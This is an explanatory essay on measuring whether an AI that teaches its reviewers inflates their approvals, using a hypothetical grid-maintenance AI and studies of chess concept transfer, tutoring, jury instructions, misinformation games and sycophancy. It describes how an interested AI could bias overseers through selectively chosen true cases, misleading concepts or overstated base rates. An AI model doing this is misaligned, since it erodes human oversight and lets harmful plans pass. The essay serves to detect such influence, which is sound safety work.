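# Measuring whether an AI teacher shifts its learners' verdicts more than accuracy justifies

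## An AI that teaches the people who judge its plans

Under human oversight, people review an AI system's proposals and can reject them. This works only if the reviewers understand a proposal well enough to tell whether it is good. When the AI knows more than they do, its plan may depend on an idea that none of them has met, and they can then do little more than guess or defer. If nobody else knows the idea either, the AI is the only possible teacher. This creates a conflict of interest, because an AI that gains from approval also gains from any lesson that produces approval, whether or not the lesson improves the reviewers' judgment.

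Suppose an AI plans maintenance for a regional power grid. Each week it proposes which transmission lines to switch off for repair and in what order, and human engineers review the plan before anyone acts on it. Some plans look reckless by ordinary rules because they switch off two lines that feed the same city. The AI bases its calculations on a pattern in how the remaining lines share the load, which the engineers have no name for. So it teaches them a course on the pattern, with diagrams, worked cases and practice plans. But its developers trained it on a reward that rises whenever reviewers approve a plan. After the course the engineers approve more of its plans, and it is hard to tell whether the additional approvals are justified.

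Learners are people, such as the engineers, whom an AI teaches and who then judge plans. A verdict is a learner's decision to approve or reject a plan. The curriculum is everything the teacher chooses to present, including the concepts, the examples, their order and the practice cases. An interested teacher, such as the grid AI, gains if verdicts go one way. A neutral teacher has the same knowledge and material but gains nothing from either verdict. Ground truth is a plan's quality, established independently of both teacher and learner. For the grid, it might come from a separate simulator or from old plans whose results the utility already knows.

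With ground truth, evaluators can compute two rates. The correct approval rate is the share of good plans that learners approve, and the false approval rate is the share of bad plans that they approve. Neither rate means much alone, because an engineer who approves every plan scores 100% on both.

Suppose the engineers judge 100 good and 100 bad plans before the course and a comparable set afterwards. The invented figures below show three possible outcomes.

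| | Good plans approved (of 100) | Bad plans approved (of 100) | All approvals (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| After: better judgment | 70 | 9 | 79 |
| After: a bare shift of verdicts | 70 | 38 | 108 |
| After: both at once | 85 | 25 | 110 |

With better judgment, the engineers approve more of the good plans and fewer of the bad. With a bare shift they have only become readier to say yes, so the extra good plans bring extra bad ones with them. The mixed case is probably the hardest to handle in practice. The engineers really have learned something and can honestly say so, yet they now let through more bad plans than they did before the course. Whatever part of the move toward the teacher's interest better separation of good from bad does not account for is an unjustified shift. (Psychologists split figures like these into sensitivity, which is how well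 a person separates good from bad, and an approval threshold, which is how much evidence the person needs before approving.)

A manager who counts only approvals sees totals of 108 and 110, which are too close to tell apart, and one who checks only the good plans sees 70 in two very different rows. Three tests could do better: giving some learners a neutral teacher and others a teacher with a stake in their verdicts, slipping in plans of known quality among the rest, and comparing how confident learners are with how often they are right.

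### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero found

All this matters only if an AI can teach experts a concept that their field lacks. The best evidence for this comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without learning from human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract concepts the program had found and teach them to some of the strongest players alive.

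They treated a concept as a unit of knowledge that appears as a direction in the network's activations, the numbers that a layer of the neural network produces for a given chess position. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching a tree of possible continuations. For each position the researchers took the continuation that the search had selected and an inferior one that it had also explored, and then solved a small optimisation problem:

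minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here v is the concept vector, z⁺ₜ holds the activations t moves into the selected line, and z⁻ₜ holds those of the inferior line at the same depth. The constraint requires the concept to be at least as present in the selected line as in the inferior one at every depth. If a plan works by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. Minimising the sum of the absolute values in v pushes most of its entries to zero, which keeps irrelevant information out. The researchers added further constraints from inferior lines that branched off later. They looked for concepts in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, with Elo ratings 75 points apart, disagreed about the best move.

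Most of the vectors were useless for teaching, so the researchers filtered them for teachability and then for novelty. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier training snapshot of AlphaZero whose top move matched the teacher's in fewer than a fifth of the concept's positions. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others. They also trained a second student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, to show how much of the gain came from copying a stronger player. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts. To test for novelty, they rebuilt each remaining vector from patterns in AlphaZero's games and again from patterns in human games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns consistently gave the closer fit. That removed another 27.1%.

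What survived can look odd to a trained player. In one position, most people would capture with the rook and attack an exposed king. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen and regroups on the other side of the board. This gives the opponent time to respond, but AlphaZero calculates that it is the only way to keep the advantage.

The human test had three phases. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first solved puzzles for three or four concepts each, with four puzzles per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, but no labels or verbal explanation of the concept. Finally, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers had allocated the puzzles to the phases at random. Three grandmasters improved from 0 to 5, 4 to 7 and 3 to 5 out of 12, and the fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together, they solved 13 of 52 puzzles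 before seeing AlphaZero's continuations and 24 of 51 afterwards. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

The study had only four players and no comparison group that took both sets of puzzles without the lesson, and Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. They also suggest that the lesson may have primed the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general, with little grasp of the particular concepts. They think players at this level are less open to such priming because they already look for non-obvious ideas, but they cannot say how much it contributed. This matters for the grid because an engineer could pick up a similar habit from a course full of alarming plans that turn out fine. An engineer who learned to assume that the AI probably has a good reason for a plan that looks reckless would approve more good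 plans and more bad ones.

### When the teacher writes the answer key

Schut and colleagues counted puzzles as solved correctly "according to AZ's solution", which they define as the move AlphaZero selected. AlphaZero therefore both taught the grandmasters and supplied the answers used to score them. Strictly, the rise from 13 to 24 means that the grandmasters chose AlphaZero's move more often. In the teachability filter, too, the student network passed by matching the teacher's top move on new positions.

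This shortcut is tolerable in chess. The rules decide who wins, so AlphaZero's results show its strength, and a move it picks after a long search is probably good. But it could still be wrong about a particular puzzle, and the researchers looked for concepts specifically in positions where a slightly different version of AlphaZero would have picked another move. An unrelated chess engine could have graded the answers independently.

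For the power grid, the shortcut would rank the worse outcome higher. Suppose the AI endorses all 200 plans in the table above. Its answer key is then "approve" for every plan, and the engineers' exam marks are the totals in the last column. Engineers who had become better judges would score 79 out of 200, while engineers who had only become more compliant would score 108. Ground truth therefore has to come from somewhere other than the teacher.

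AlphaZero also resembles a neutral teacher much more than an interested one, because its training rewarded winning games and did not depend on the grandmasters' answers.

### Ordinary teaching with an independent exam

A much larger experiment avoids the answer-key problem, although it concerns ordinary school knowledge. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) measured how much people learned in one hour of preparation for the GRE, a standardised test for admission to US graduate schools. They randomly assigned participants to one of 13 AI tutors, a human tutor on a video call, or a control group that watched educational videos on unrelated subjects. Their analysis covered 2,383 people. Former GRE question writers wrote new 27-question tests for use before and after the hour, and no tutor, human or AI, saw the final questions.

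AI tutoring raised scores by 6.15 percentage points more than the control condition did (95% confidence interval 4.08 to 8.21), or about one and a half to two extra correct answers. The AI tutors as a group trailed the human tutors by 0.58 points. The 90% interval ran from 2.18 points behind to 1.03 ahead, well inside the equivalence margin of 4.09 points either way. When the two sections were analyzed separately, the quantitative section met the standard for equivalence but the verbal section did not.

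The marks came from independent examiners, which makes them firmer evidence of real learning than the chess scores. During the lessons, the AI tutors wrote their own practice problems and answer keys, and students disputed about 11% of the answers to quantitative problems from the tutor whose answers were disputed most. Those disputes are not confirmed errors, but if learning had been scored against the tutors' own keys, there would have been no way to tell which disputes were justified. No group practised alone, so some of the gain may come from working through problems rather than from the tutor. The final test followed immediately, so retention is unknown. Handshake AI, whose platform supplied the students, funded the work.

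Northcutt and colleagues gave the tutors no stake in which answers students chose, and neither their students nor the grandmasters had to approve or reject anything. There appears to be no published experiment in which an AI teaches people a new concept, those people judge the AI's plans, and the AI gains from one particular verdict. Evidence on that situation has to come from studies of similar ones.

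### Manipulation by process and by outcome

"Manipulation" can mean an unjustified shift in a person's verdicts or an improper way of influencing them, and either can occur without the other. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) separates the two meanings in setting out the basis for Google DeepMind's experiments on the subject. It defines persuasion as any influence that aims to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion does this with facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and leaves the person free to weigh them. Manipulation gets around the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. On this definition, the process makes manipulation wrong, even if the attempt fails.

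The other definition is based on outcomes, specifically whether a person's beliefs or behaviour changed and whether the change left them worse off. Akbulut and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act as roughly this kind of law, because it prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. For reviewers, the relevant harm is worse decisions, which on the grid means more bad plans going ahead.

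The grid AI could meet either definition without meeting the other. If it invents a deadline to hurry the engineers and they ignore it, the process is manipulative but their decisions are no worse. If it shows them only true and relevant cases, but selects them in a way that leaves the engineers too trusting, their decisions get worse, although an inspector reading the transcript may find nothing to object to. Tests that count correct and false approvals measure outcomes, so they can detect the effect of a true but lopsided course without a list of forbidden tricks. However, they cannot identify how the shift came about. Akbulut and colleagues' measure of changed beliefs has the same limit. They call it "persuasive efficacy" because honest persuasion and manipulation may both have contributed to the change.

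Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as deliberate, but approval rates don't measure intent. A course that makes engineers too ready to approve might come from an AI that has learned which lessons earn reward, from an AI that overrates its own plans and teaches accordingly, or from an unlucky choice of examples. Comparing the AI with a neutral teacher helps narrow this down. If both teachers have the same knowledge and material, and verdicts move further under the one that gains from approval, the incentive is the likely cause of the difference. Even then, the incentive may have shaped the system's behaviour through training without the system having anything that could properly be called a plan to mislead. Unchanged verdicts don't rule out intent either, since an AI might have tried to move them and failed.

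## Telling better judgment from greater readiness to approve

An engineer who reviews the grid AI's plan must judge it by an impression formed from the diagrams, the load figures and what she remembers of the course. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1950s for tasks such as hearing a faint tone, is a simple model of how such impressions become verdicts. In this model, each plan produces some amount of evidence in its favour. Good plans produce more on average than bad ones, but the two groups overlap because impressions are noisy. The engineer approves a plan when the evidence passes a threshold that she sets, knowingly or not.

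A course can change her verdicts by pulling the two groups apart or by moving the threshold. To separate these effects, take a scale of evidence whose zero lies halfway between the groups. The average good plan sits at +d′/2 and the average bad plan at −d′/2, so d′ is the distance between them. The threshold sits at c. In the simplest version of the theory, both groups form bell curves with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. The engineer approves whatever lies above c, which gives:

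z(correct approval rate) = d′/2 − c

z(false approval rate) = −d′/2 − c

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% gives 0, because half the curve lies on each side of the middle, while 84% gives about +1 and 16% about −1. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves only the sensitivity, and adding them leaves only the threshold:

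d′ = z(correct approval rate) − z(false approval rate)

c = −½ [z(correct approval rate) + z(false approval rate)]

If d′ is 0, the engineer cannot tell good plans from bad ones at all. If c is 0, she rejects good plans as often as she approves bad ones. If c is negative, she needs less evidence to approve a plan.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, depends on both judgment and readiness to approve. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of two people who try to pick out faces they have seen before. The first says yes to 84% of the old faces and 16% of the new ones, and the second says yes to 98% and 50%. Both have a d′ of 2.0, so they tell old faces from new ones equally well. They differ only in c, which is 0 for the first and −1 for the second, meaning that the second is readier to say yes. That difference lowers the second person's accuracy to 74%,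 compared with 84% for the first, and makes their memory look worse.

### Four groups of engineers

The example below applies the formulas to invented figures for engineers who start with no bias towards approval or rejection. Each group judges 100 good and 100 bad plans.

| Engineers | Good plans approved | Bad plans approved | All approvals | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untaught | 60 | 40 | 50% | 60% | 0.51 | 0 |
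| After honest teaching | 80 | 20 | 50% | 80% | 1.68 | 0 |
| After biased teaching | 80 | 62 | 71% | 59% | 0.54 | −0.57 |
| After mixed teaching | 90 | 50 | 70% | 70% | 1.28 | −0.64 |

For the biased course, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.62) is 0.305. The difference is 0.54, almost the same as the untaught engineers' sensitivity. Half the sum, with its sign reversed, is −0.57. The course taught the engineers almost nothing about plans, but it raised approvals from 50% to 71%. Accuracy fell by only one point, so a utility that tracked accuracy would probably not notice the change.

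Accuracy rose by ten points in the mixed course, which would look like a success, but it could have risen further. Engineers with a d′ of 1.28 who kept their threshold at 0 would approve about 74 good plans and 26 bad ones, for an accuracy of 74%. With the lower threshold, they approve 16 more good plans and 24 more bad ones.

This may understate the damage, because accuracy counts both errors as equally bad. On a power grid, approving a bad plan is presumably worse than rejecting a good one. If each good plan rejected counts as one point of harm and each bad plan approved counts as three, the untaught engineers do 160 points of harm, the honestly taught ones 80, and those given biased teaching 206. Engineers given mixed teaching also do 160, so the utility is no better off even though the course improved their judgment.

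### When a lower threshold is justified

A threshold that moves is not evidence of bad teaching in itself. Where it ought to lie depends on how common good plans are and on how much each error costs. Let p be the share of good plans, A the cost of approving a bad one and R the cost of rejecting a good one. With bell curves of equal spread, evidence at point x on the scale is e^(d′x) times as likely to come from a good plan as from a bad one. Approval has the lower expected cost when this ratio exceeds [(1 − p)/p] × [A/R]. Solving for x gives the best threshold:

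c* = (1/d′) × ln( [(1 − p)/p] × [A/R] )

If half the plans are good and both errors are equally harmful, c* is 0. It falls when a larger share of the plans are good, and rises when approving a bad plan does more harm.

The best threshold also depends on d′. Suppose half the plans for a grid are good, and approving a bad one is three times as bad as rejecting a good one. Untaught engineers, with a d′ of 0.51, tell plans apart so poorly that they should reject nearly everything. Their best threshold is 2.17, at which they would approve about 3% of good plans and 1% of bad ones. Honest teaching that raises d′ to 1.68 lowers the best threshold to 0.65, at which they would approve about 57% of good plans and 7% of bad ones. Total approvals would rise from about 2% to 32%, and better judgment would justify the entire fall in c. An evaluator who treated every fall in c as manipulation would wrongly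 fault this teaching. Evaluators should instead compare the learners' actual threshold with the best threshold for their current d′.

Evaluators also need to know p, the share of plans that are good, and a teacher with a stake in the verdicts has a reason to overstate it. Suppose the grid AI tells the engineers that most of its plans are good. If that is true, it is sensible for them to use that information, and it should affect the threshold a great deal for people with little sensitivity. With equal costs, the threshold of −0.57 after the biased course would be best if just 58% of plans were good. If 80% were good, the best threshold for the same engineers would be about −2.6, which means approving almost everything. A small overstatement of p can therefore make a biased threshold look reasonable, so evaluators have to get p from ground truth.

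People can also be too reluctant to accept what an AI proposes. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled over 41,000 judgments from ten datasets, including medical diagnosis and deepfake detection. When people's first judgment disagreed with the AI's, they adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Applying the formulas to these averages gives a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and also reluctant to accept advice. Yet the AI was right in roughly three out of five disagreements. If both errors are equally bad, the best c would have been about −1.1. A lesson that only made these people more willing to defer would have improved their accuracy, at least until the AI was replaced with a worse one.

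### When the two groups have different spreads

The formulas for d′ and c assume that evidence for good plans and evidence for bad plans vary equally. That assumption could easily be wrong on the grid, since a plan can be bad in many ways and some are much more obvious than others. Suppose the average good plan still lies one unit above the average bad one, but the bad plans have a standard deviation of 1.5 and the good plans have one of 1. With a strict threshold, the engineers approve 31% of good plans and 16% of bad ones, which gives a d′ of 0.50. If a course lowers their threshold by one unit and does nothing else, they approve 69% and 37%, and d′ rises to 0.83 even though they are no better at telling good plans from bad.

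Evaluators can avoid this problem by having engineers rate each plan, say from 1 to 7, and measuring the engineers' judgment at several thresholds. They first count only plans rated 7 as approved and calculate the correct and false approval rates. Then they do the same for plans rated 6 or above, 5 or above, and so on. Plotting the correct approval rate against the false approval rate at each threshold produces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If an engineer is guessing, the points lie on the diagonal. The better an engineer separates good plans from bad, the further the curve bows towards the top left corner. If only the engineer's threshold for approval changes, the points move along the same curve.

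The usual summary is the area under the curve (AUC), which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. It is the chance that a randomly chosen good plan gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counted as half. Joining the points with straight lines and adding up the strips beneath them gives:

AUC = ½ Σ (Hₖ₊₁ + Hₖ)(Fₖ₊₁ − Fₖ)

Here H is the correct approval rate and F the false approval rate at each cut-off, starting from the corner where both are zero. The straight lines miss a little of the area under the curve, so the result is slightly too low, but the calculation does not assume bell curves or equal spreads.

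Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, used this method and added a caution about the threshold. A person who approves more of everything may have lowered their standard of evidence, or the lesson may have made every plan, good or bad, look better while the standard did not change. The verdicts look the same in both cases. The difference matters for repairing the harm, because telling engineers to be stricter would address a lowered standard but not an inflated view of every plan.

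### Instructions that made jurors sceptical

Some of the clearest examples of a lesson that moves the threshold come from courtrooms, where the judge is the teacher and jurors decide between guilty and not guilty. In 2012 New Jersey introduced a detailed jury instruction explaining how memory works and why eyewitnesses pick out the wrong person. Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015), in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, tested it on 335 mock jurors, who watched a 30-to-40-minute video of a murder trial. The case depended on a witness who had identified the defendant from photographs.

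The researchers filmed a strong and a weak version of the identification. In the strong version, the officer running the lineup did not know which photograph showed the suspect, warned the witness that the culprit might not be there, and used eight photographs. In the weak version, the officer knew, gave no warning, and used five. Some jurors heard the New Jersey instruction, which covers these points explicitly and recommends at least six photographs, so they had been told how to recognise the weak version. The rest heard a short standard instruction modelled on Florida's.

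Under the standard instruction, 26% of jurors convicted on the strong identification and 23% on the weak one, compared with 12% and 9% under the New Jersey instruction. If a conviction on strong evidence counts as a correct approval and one on weak evidence as a false approval, d′ rose from about 0.10 to 0.17 and c from 0.69 to 1.26. Jurors became much harder to convince but hardly any better at telling the strong identification from the weak one. They did not appear to notice a problem. On average they rated their understanding of either instruction above 5.5 out of 6, and the instruction made no significant difference to their confidence in the verdict.

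Each version had only 80 to 88 jurors, so the 12% and 9% represent about ten and seven people. An experiment this small could easily miss a moderate gain in sensitivity. But in *Henderson Instructions*, Dillon, Jones and colleagues (2017) tested 468 adults eligible for jury service and also found that the overall effect was general scepticism without better discrimination. They varied both the police procedure and the conditions in which the witness saw the crime. The instructions changed how jurors perceived the identification, but this did not carry over to their verdicts.

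An older cautionary instruction, known as *Telfaire*, may have done worse. In an experiment by Greene that Papailiou and colleagues describe, it cut convictions on a strong identification from 41% to 7%, while convictions on a weak one stayed at 3%. d′ therefore fell from about 1.65 to 0.41, although estimates from rates so close to zero are unreliable.

A teaching aid on the same subject did much better. Pawlenko and colleagues showed students 24 slides about eyewitness reliability before having them read a murder case. With standard instructions, about 30% of students convicted whether the identification was strong or weak. After the slides, 55% convicted on the strong identification and 16% on the weak one. By the same calculation, d′ rose from about 0 to 1.12, while c barely moved, from 0.52 to 0.43. So the subject can be taught, and something about how the judge's instruction presents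 it seems to hinder learning.

Papailiou and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The New Jersey instruction took about 15 minutes to read, compared with five for the standard one, and the length alone may have made jurors worry about eyewitnesses. Jurors may also have wondered why the judge was emphasising the issue so much, and concluded that this witness could not be trusted. Earlier work by Cutler and colleagues fits the second explanation. Expert witnesses in an adversarial setting made jurors more sensitive to the quality of an identification, whereas a court-appointed expert only made them more sceptical. People may examine a partisan's claims closely but accept a trusted source's apparent message without working through the details. If so, a teacher with no stake in the verdict could still shift learners' thresholds substantially, which complicates any comparison between neutral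 and interested teachers.

Scepticism might still have been an improvement. Papailiou and colleagues cite the legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. That view implies a high A/R in the formula for c*, and so a high threshold. But a court that wanted only a higher threshold could ask for one in a sentence instead of spending 15 minutes explaining how memory works.

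### The dispute over *Bad News*

In the online game *Bad News*, players spend about 15 minutes building a following by spreading fake news, using six techniques that include conspiracy theories, emotional language and impersonation. The game is meant to help them recognise these techniques elsewhere. Researchers had players rate the reliability of headlines from 1 to 7 before and after the game. Ratings of fake headlines fell, which the developers took as evidence that the game works. But these ratings would also fall if players had become more suspicious of all news.

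Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed the ratings with ROC curves, treating "true" as equivalent to approval. They measured each group's lean on an index from −1 (calling everything true) to +1 (calling everything fake). The figures below come from two experiments with control groups, one on *Bad News* and one on *Go Viral!*, a shorter game about COVID-19 misinformation.

| Group | AUC before | AUC after | Lean before | Lean after |
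|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News* players (96) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Control group (102) | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| *Go Viral!* players (151) | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Control group (235) | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

In both experiments the players became clearly more inclined to call headlines fake, and the control groups shifted much less. The *Bad News* players' gain in AUC was too small to distinguish from chance. The *Go Viral!* players' gain was statistically significant, but so was the gain in the control group, who had played *Tetris*. Presumably the later headlines were easier to tell apart.

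The largest dataset, with 13,564 players, did show a small improvement, from 0.88 to 0.91. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, discount it because of the test material. The two true headlines had been widely reported, and players' trust in them was close to the top of the scale before the game. Many players were probably certain that these headlines were true but could be less sure about the fake ones, which the researchers had invented. If suspicion lowers ratings only where people are unsure, it will look like better judgment in a test like this. The same could happen on the grid if the good plans in the test were famous successes.

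Seabrooke and colleagues also retested the most favourable result. An experiment with 1,002 people in India had found a moderate gain in sensitivity, but everyone had seen one set of headlines before playing and another set afterwards. Seabrooke and colleagues gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants and reversed the order of the sets for about half of them. The AUC was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it. The lean towards calling news fake rose from 0.05 to 0.09, a change that could well be due to chance. The retest therefore found neither the gain in sensitivity nor a clear overall move towards suspicion. It had no control group, and each test contained only two true headlines and six fake ones.

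Researchers who support the games, including some of the developers, replied that players need practice with feedback on both real and fake items. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) had 191 people play *Bad News* and then rate 12 new posts, nine fake and three real. Half of them learned after each rating whether it was right and which technique, if any, the post used. A week later, everyone rated the posts they had seen before the game. Compared with the group without feedback, the feedback group lowered their ratings of fake posts by a further 0.56 standard deviations and raised their ratings of real ones by 1.03. Greater suspicion of all posts can't explain this result, because it would have lowered the ratings of real posts too.

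The kind of feedback may partly explain the size of the gain. People received praise only for ratings near the ends of the scale, so the feedback rewarded strong verdicts as well as correct ones. In a second experiment, one group learned only whether each rating was right or wrong. Their ratings still moved in the right direction on both kinds of post, by 0.35 and 0.47 standard deviations.

Leder and colleagues then added shorter feedback exercises to the public versions of *Bad News* and a similar game. They could not assign players to versions at random, so they compared different periods. Without feedback, players of both games also came to trust real news less. With feedback, *Bad News* players' sensitivity improved only slightly, by 0.06, 0.06 and 0.19 standard deviations in three tests, according to ROC analyses listed by Seabrooke and colleagues. One of the two smaller improvements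 could be chance. In the test that also included players without feedback, those players shifted towards suspicion by 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 for players who did the exercise. The principle seems sound, but a few practice headlines at the end of a game help only a little.

A much larger analysis has since challenged the claim that the games only make people more suspicious. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious or more credulous overall. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls the result a direct rebuttal of the earlier reanalysis.

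The analysis with the larger sample deserves weight, but pooling more experiments doesn't remove problems that many of them share, such as a handful of headlines and tests in a fixed order. One of its authors, Sander van der Linden, also helped develop and test *Bad News*. Lessons of this kind probably improve discrimination somewhat, but the case for the original game without feedback remains weak. The dispute shows how hard it is to get a clear answer from tests with few items, so a utility would need many more than eight plans to learn how a course had affected its engineers' judgment.

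### Similar accuracy with different thresholds

The way an AI presents its help can also shift people's thresholds without teaching them anything. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people sets of 16 words, some meant to mislead, and asked whether a particular theme was present in each set. The participants did ten rounds with feedback and ten without. A control group worked alone. Three groups saw a recommendation from GPT-4 that was right 70% of the time. One of these saw only the recommendation, one also saw an explanation, and one also had a tool for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group could explore the evidence and the uncertainties but got no recommendation from the AI.

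Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups, but thresholds did. Compared with the control group, the threshold, c, was 0.19 lower with a recommendation alone, 0.21 lower with a recommendation and the exploration tool, and 0.34 lower with a recommendation and an explanation. Without a recommendation it was 0.09 lower, which could be chance. People who saw a recommendation, alone or with an explanation, also lowered their thresholds between the practice rounds and the test rounds. Those who knew more about this kind of task had a higher d′, but their thresholds were no different. For the grid, this means that choosing the most expert engineers as reviewers might not protect the utility against a shift.

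Benk and Miller call the lower thresholds a "hidden bias". That may be too harsh, because the control group was already very strict, with a c of about 1.16 in their model. If half the puzzles contained the theme and both errors were equally serious, the best threshold would be 0, and the recommendations would have moved people towards it. But the strict threshold might well be better in the forensic work that inspired the task, where saying yes can mean accusing an innocent person.

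## How true lessons can still bias a verdict

The utility could hire a fact-checker to remove every false statement from the grid AI's course, including invented cases and wrong load figures. But the course also depends on choices that no single statement reveals. The teacher decides which past plans to show or leave out, in what order to present them, and which concept the engineers use to sort them.

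Suppose the utility has records of 200 past plans that switched off two lines feeding the same city. Of the 100 spring plans, 90 went well. Of the 100 summer plans, when air conditioning pushes up demand, only 30 did. The AI builds its course from 20 of the spring plans, 18 of which went well, and reports every figure correctly.

An engineer who takes these cases as typical will conclude that about 90% of such plans are good, although the share in the full records is 60%. Suppose both errors are equally bad and she has the sensitivity of the honestly taught group in the earlier example, a d′ of 1.68. Her best threshold would be −0.24 if 60% of plans were good and −1.31 if 90% were. With the lower threshold, she approves 98% of good plans instead of 86%, but also 68% of bad plans instead of 27%. Her reasoning is sound given what she saw, but she wrongly assumes that the AI picked typical cases.

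A concept can mislead even when the sample is complete. Suppose the AI shows all 200 plans but teaches the engineers to treat them as a single kind, defined by how the remaining lines share the load. The engineers see a success rate of 60% and apply it to a summer plan whose real chance of success is 30%. They would notice the problem only if they sorted the plans by season, which the course gave them no reason to do.

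The order of cases should matter least, because an ideal reasoner who sees a fixed set of independent cases ends up with the same belief whatever order they come in. But a person who has formed a rule from five early successes may treat the first failure as an exception, and someone who stops halfway judges only from the cases shown first.

### Growing surer without learning anything

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) worked out what happens to a learner who doesn't know that her examples were selected. They were interested in sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with their users. Their learner is Bayesian, meaning she gives each hypothesis a probability and revises it according to how well that hypothesis predicted the new evidence.

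She starts with some evidence d₀ and gives each hypothesis h a probability p(h | d₀). She picks one hypothesis, h*, with a chance equal to its probability, and tells the chatbot. The chatbot replies with an example, d₁, and she updates by Bayes' rule:

p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) / Σₖ p(d₁ | k) p(k | d₀)

The denominator sums over all her hypotheses, k, and is the overall chance she gave to seeing d₁. If the examples came from the world, repeating this step would lead her to whichever hypothesis predicts the world best. But the chatbot draws its example from p(d | h*), so she sees what would be typical if her guess were right.

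Now take the average over all the guesses she might have made. The chance that the chatbot shows her d₁ is p(d₁ | h*) multiplied by p(h* | d₀), added up over every possible h*. That is the same sum as the denominator, so the two cancel when her updated belief is averaged over the examples she might see:

average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = Σ p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) = p(h | d₀)

The last sum runs over all possible examples, whose probabilities under any one hypothesis add up to 1, so on average belief does not change. The learners can learn nothing from the examples because the real state of the world does not enter the calculation. But each learner keeps receiving examples that fit her own guess, so she grows more confident in it.

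Suppose engineers are deciding whether 90% or 50% of a group of plans are good. Half of them guess 90%, half guess 50%, and the AI draws ten cases to suit each guess. An engineer who guessed 90% will typically see nine good plans out of ten, which makes her 97.5% sure that she was right. One who guessed 50% will typically see five, which makes him more than 99% sure that he was right. How the plans actually turned out doesn't affect either engineer's verdict.

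This teacher only flatters its learners, so their errors point in different directions. A teacher with a stake in the outcome would choose examples that support the conclusion that suits it, whatever the learner guessed. If the grid AI drew every engineer's cases as though 90% of plans were good, both halves of the engineers would become sure that 90% were good, and their average estimate would shift along with the individual ones.

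### The rule-discovery experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. They guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. An AI agent running on GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence, and they guessed and rated again, for three rounds in all.

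The researchers randomly varied how the agent chose its sequences. For someone who guessed "increases by 2", it might show 8-10-12, which fits the guess, or 2-8-14, which doesn't. Both fit the true rule. A third group saw even numbers from a random list, regardless of their guesses, and a fourth used GPT-5.1 with no instructions about choosing sequences.

| How the AI chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
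|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To break the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A fifth version, with instructions to validate the person's thinking enthusiastically, led 11.8% to the rule.

People who saw sequences that fitted their guess became more confident, although more than nine in ten of them were wrong. A sequence such as 8-10-12 is a valid example of even numbers, but people were misled because they did not see sequences that did not fit their guess. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as the one instructed to confirm guesses, so a course can mislead learners in this way even if nobody designed it to be biased.

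Sequences that contradicted the guess led to only about half as many discoveries as random ones. If that holds more widely, the utility would need to do more than make the AI challenge its engineers, because cases chosen to contradict someone are still a selected sample.

The evidence is stronger for confidence than for discovery. The difference in discovery between people shown sequences that fitted their guess and people shown sequences that broke it could be chance, but the difference between the random-sequence group and the ordinary chatbot group was large and statistically significant. About 16% of the random group left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the group whose guesses the AI confirmed, which may have distorted the comparison between them. The puzzle was also abstract, took about five minutes and had no stakes.

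### When the learner suspects selection

An engineer who knows that the AI gains from approval might discount what it shows her. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) examined how much that would help in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, using simulated users who reason perfectly.

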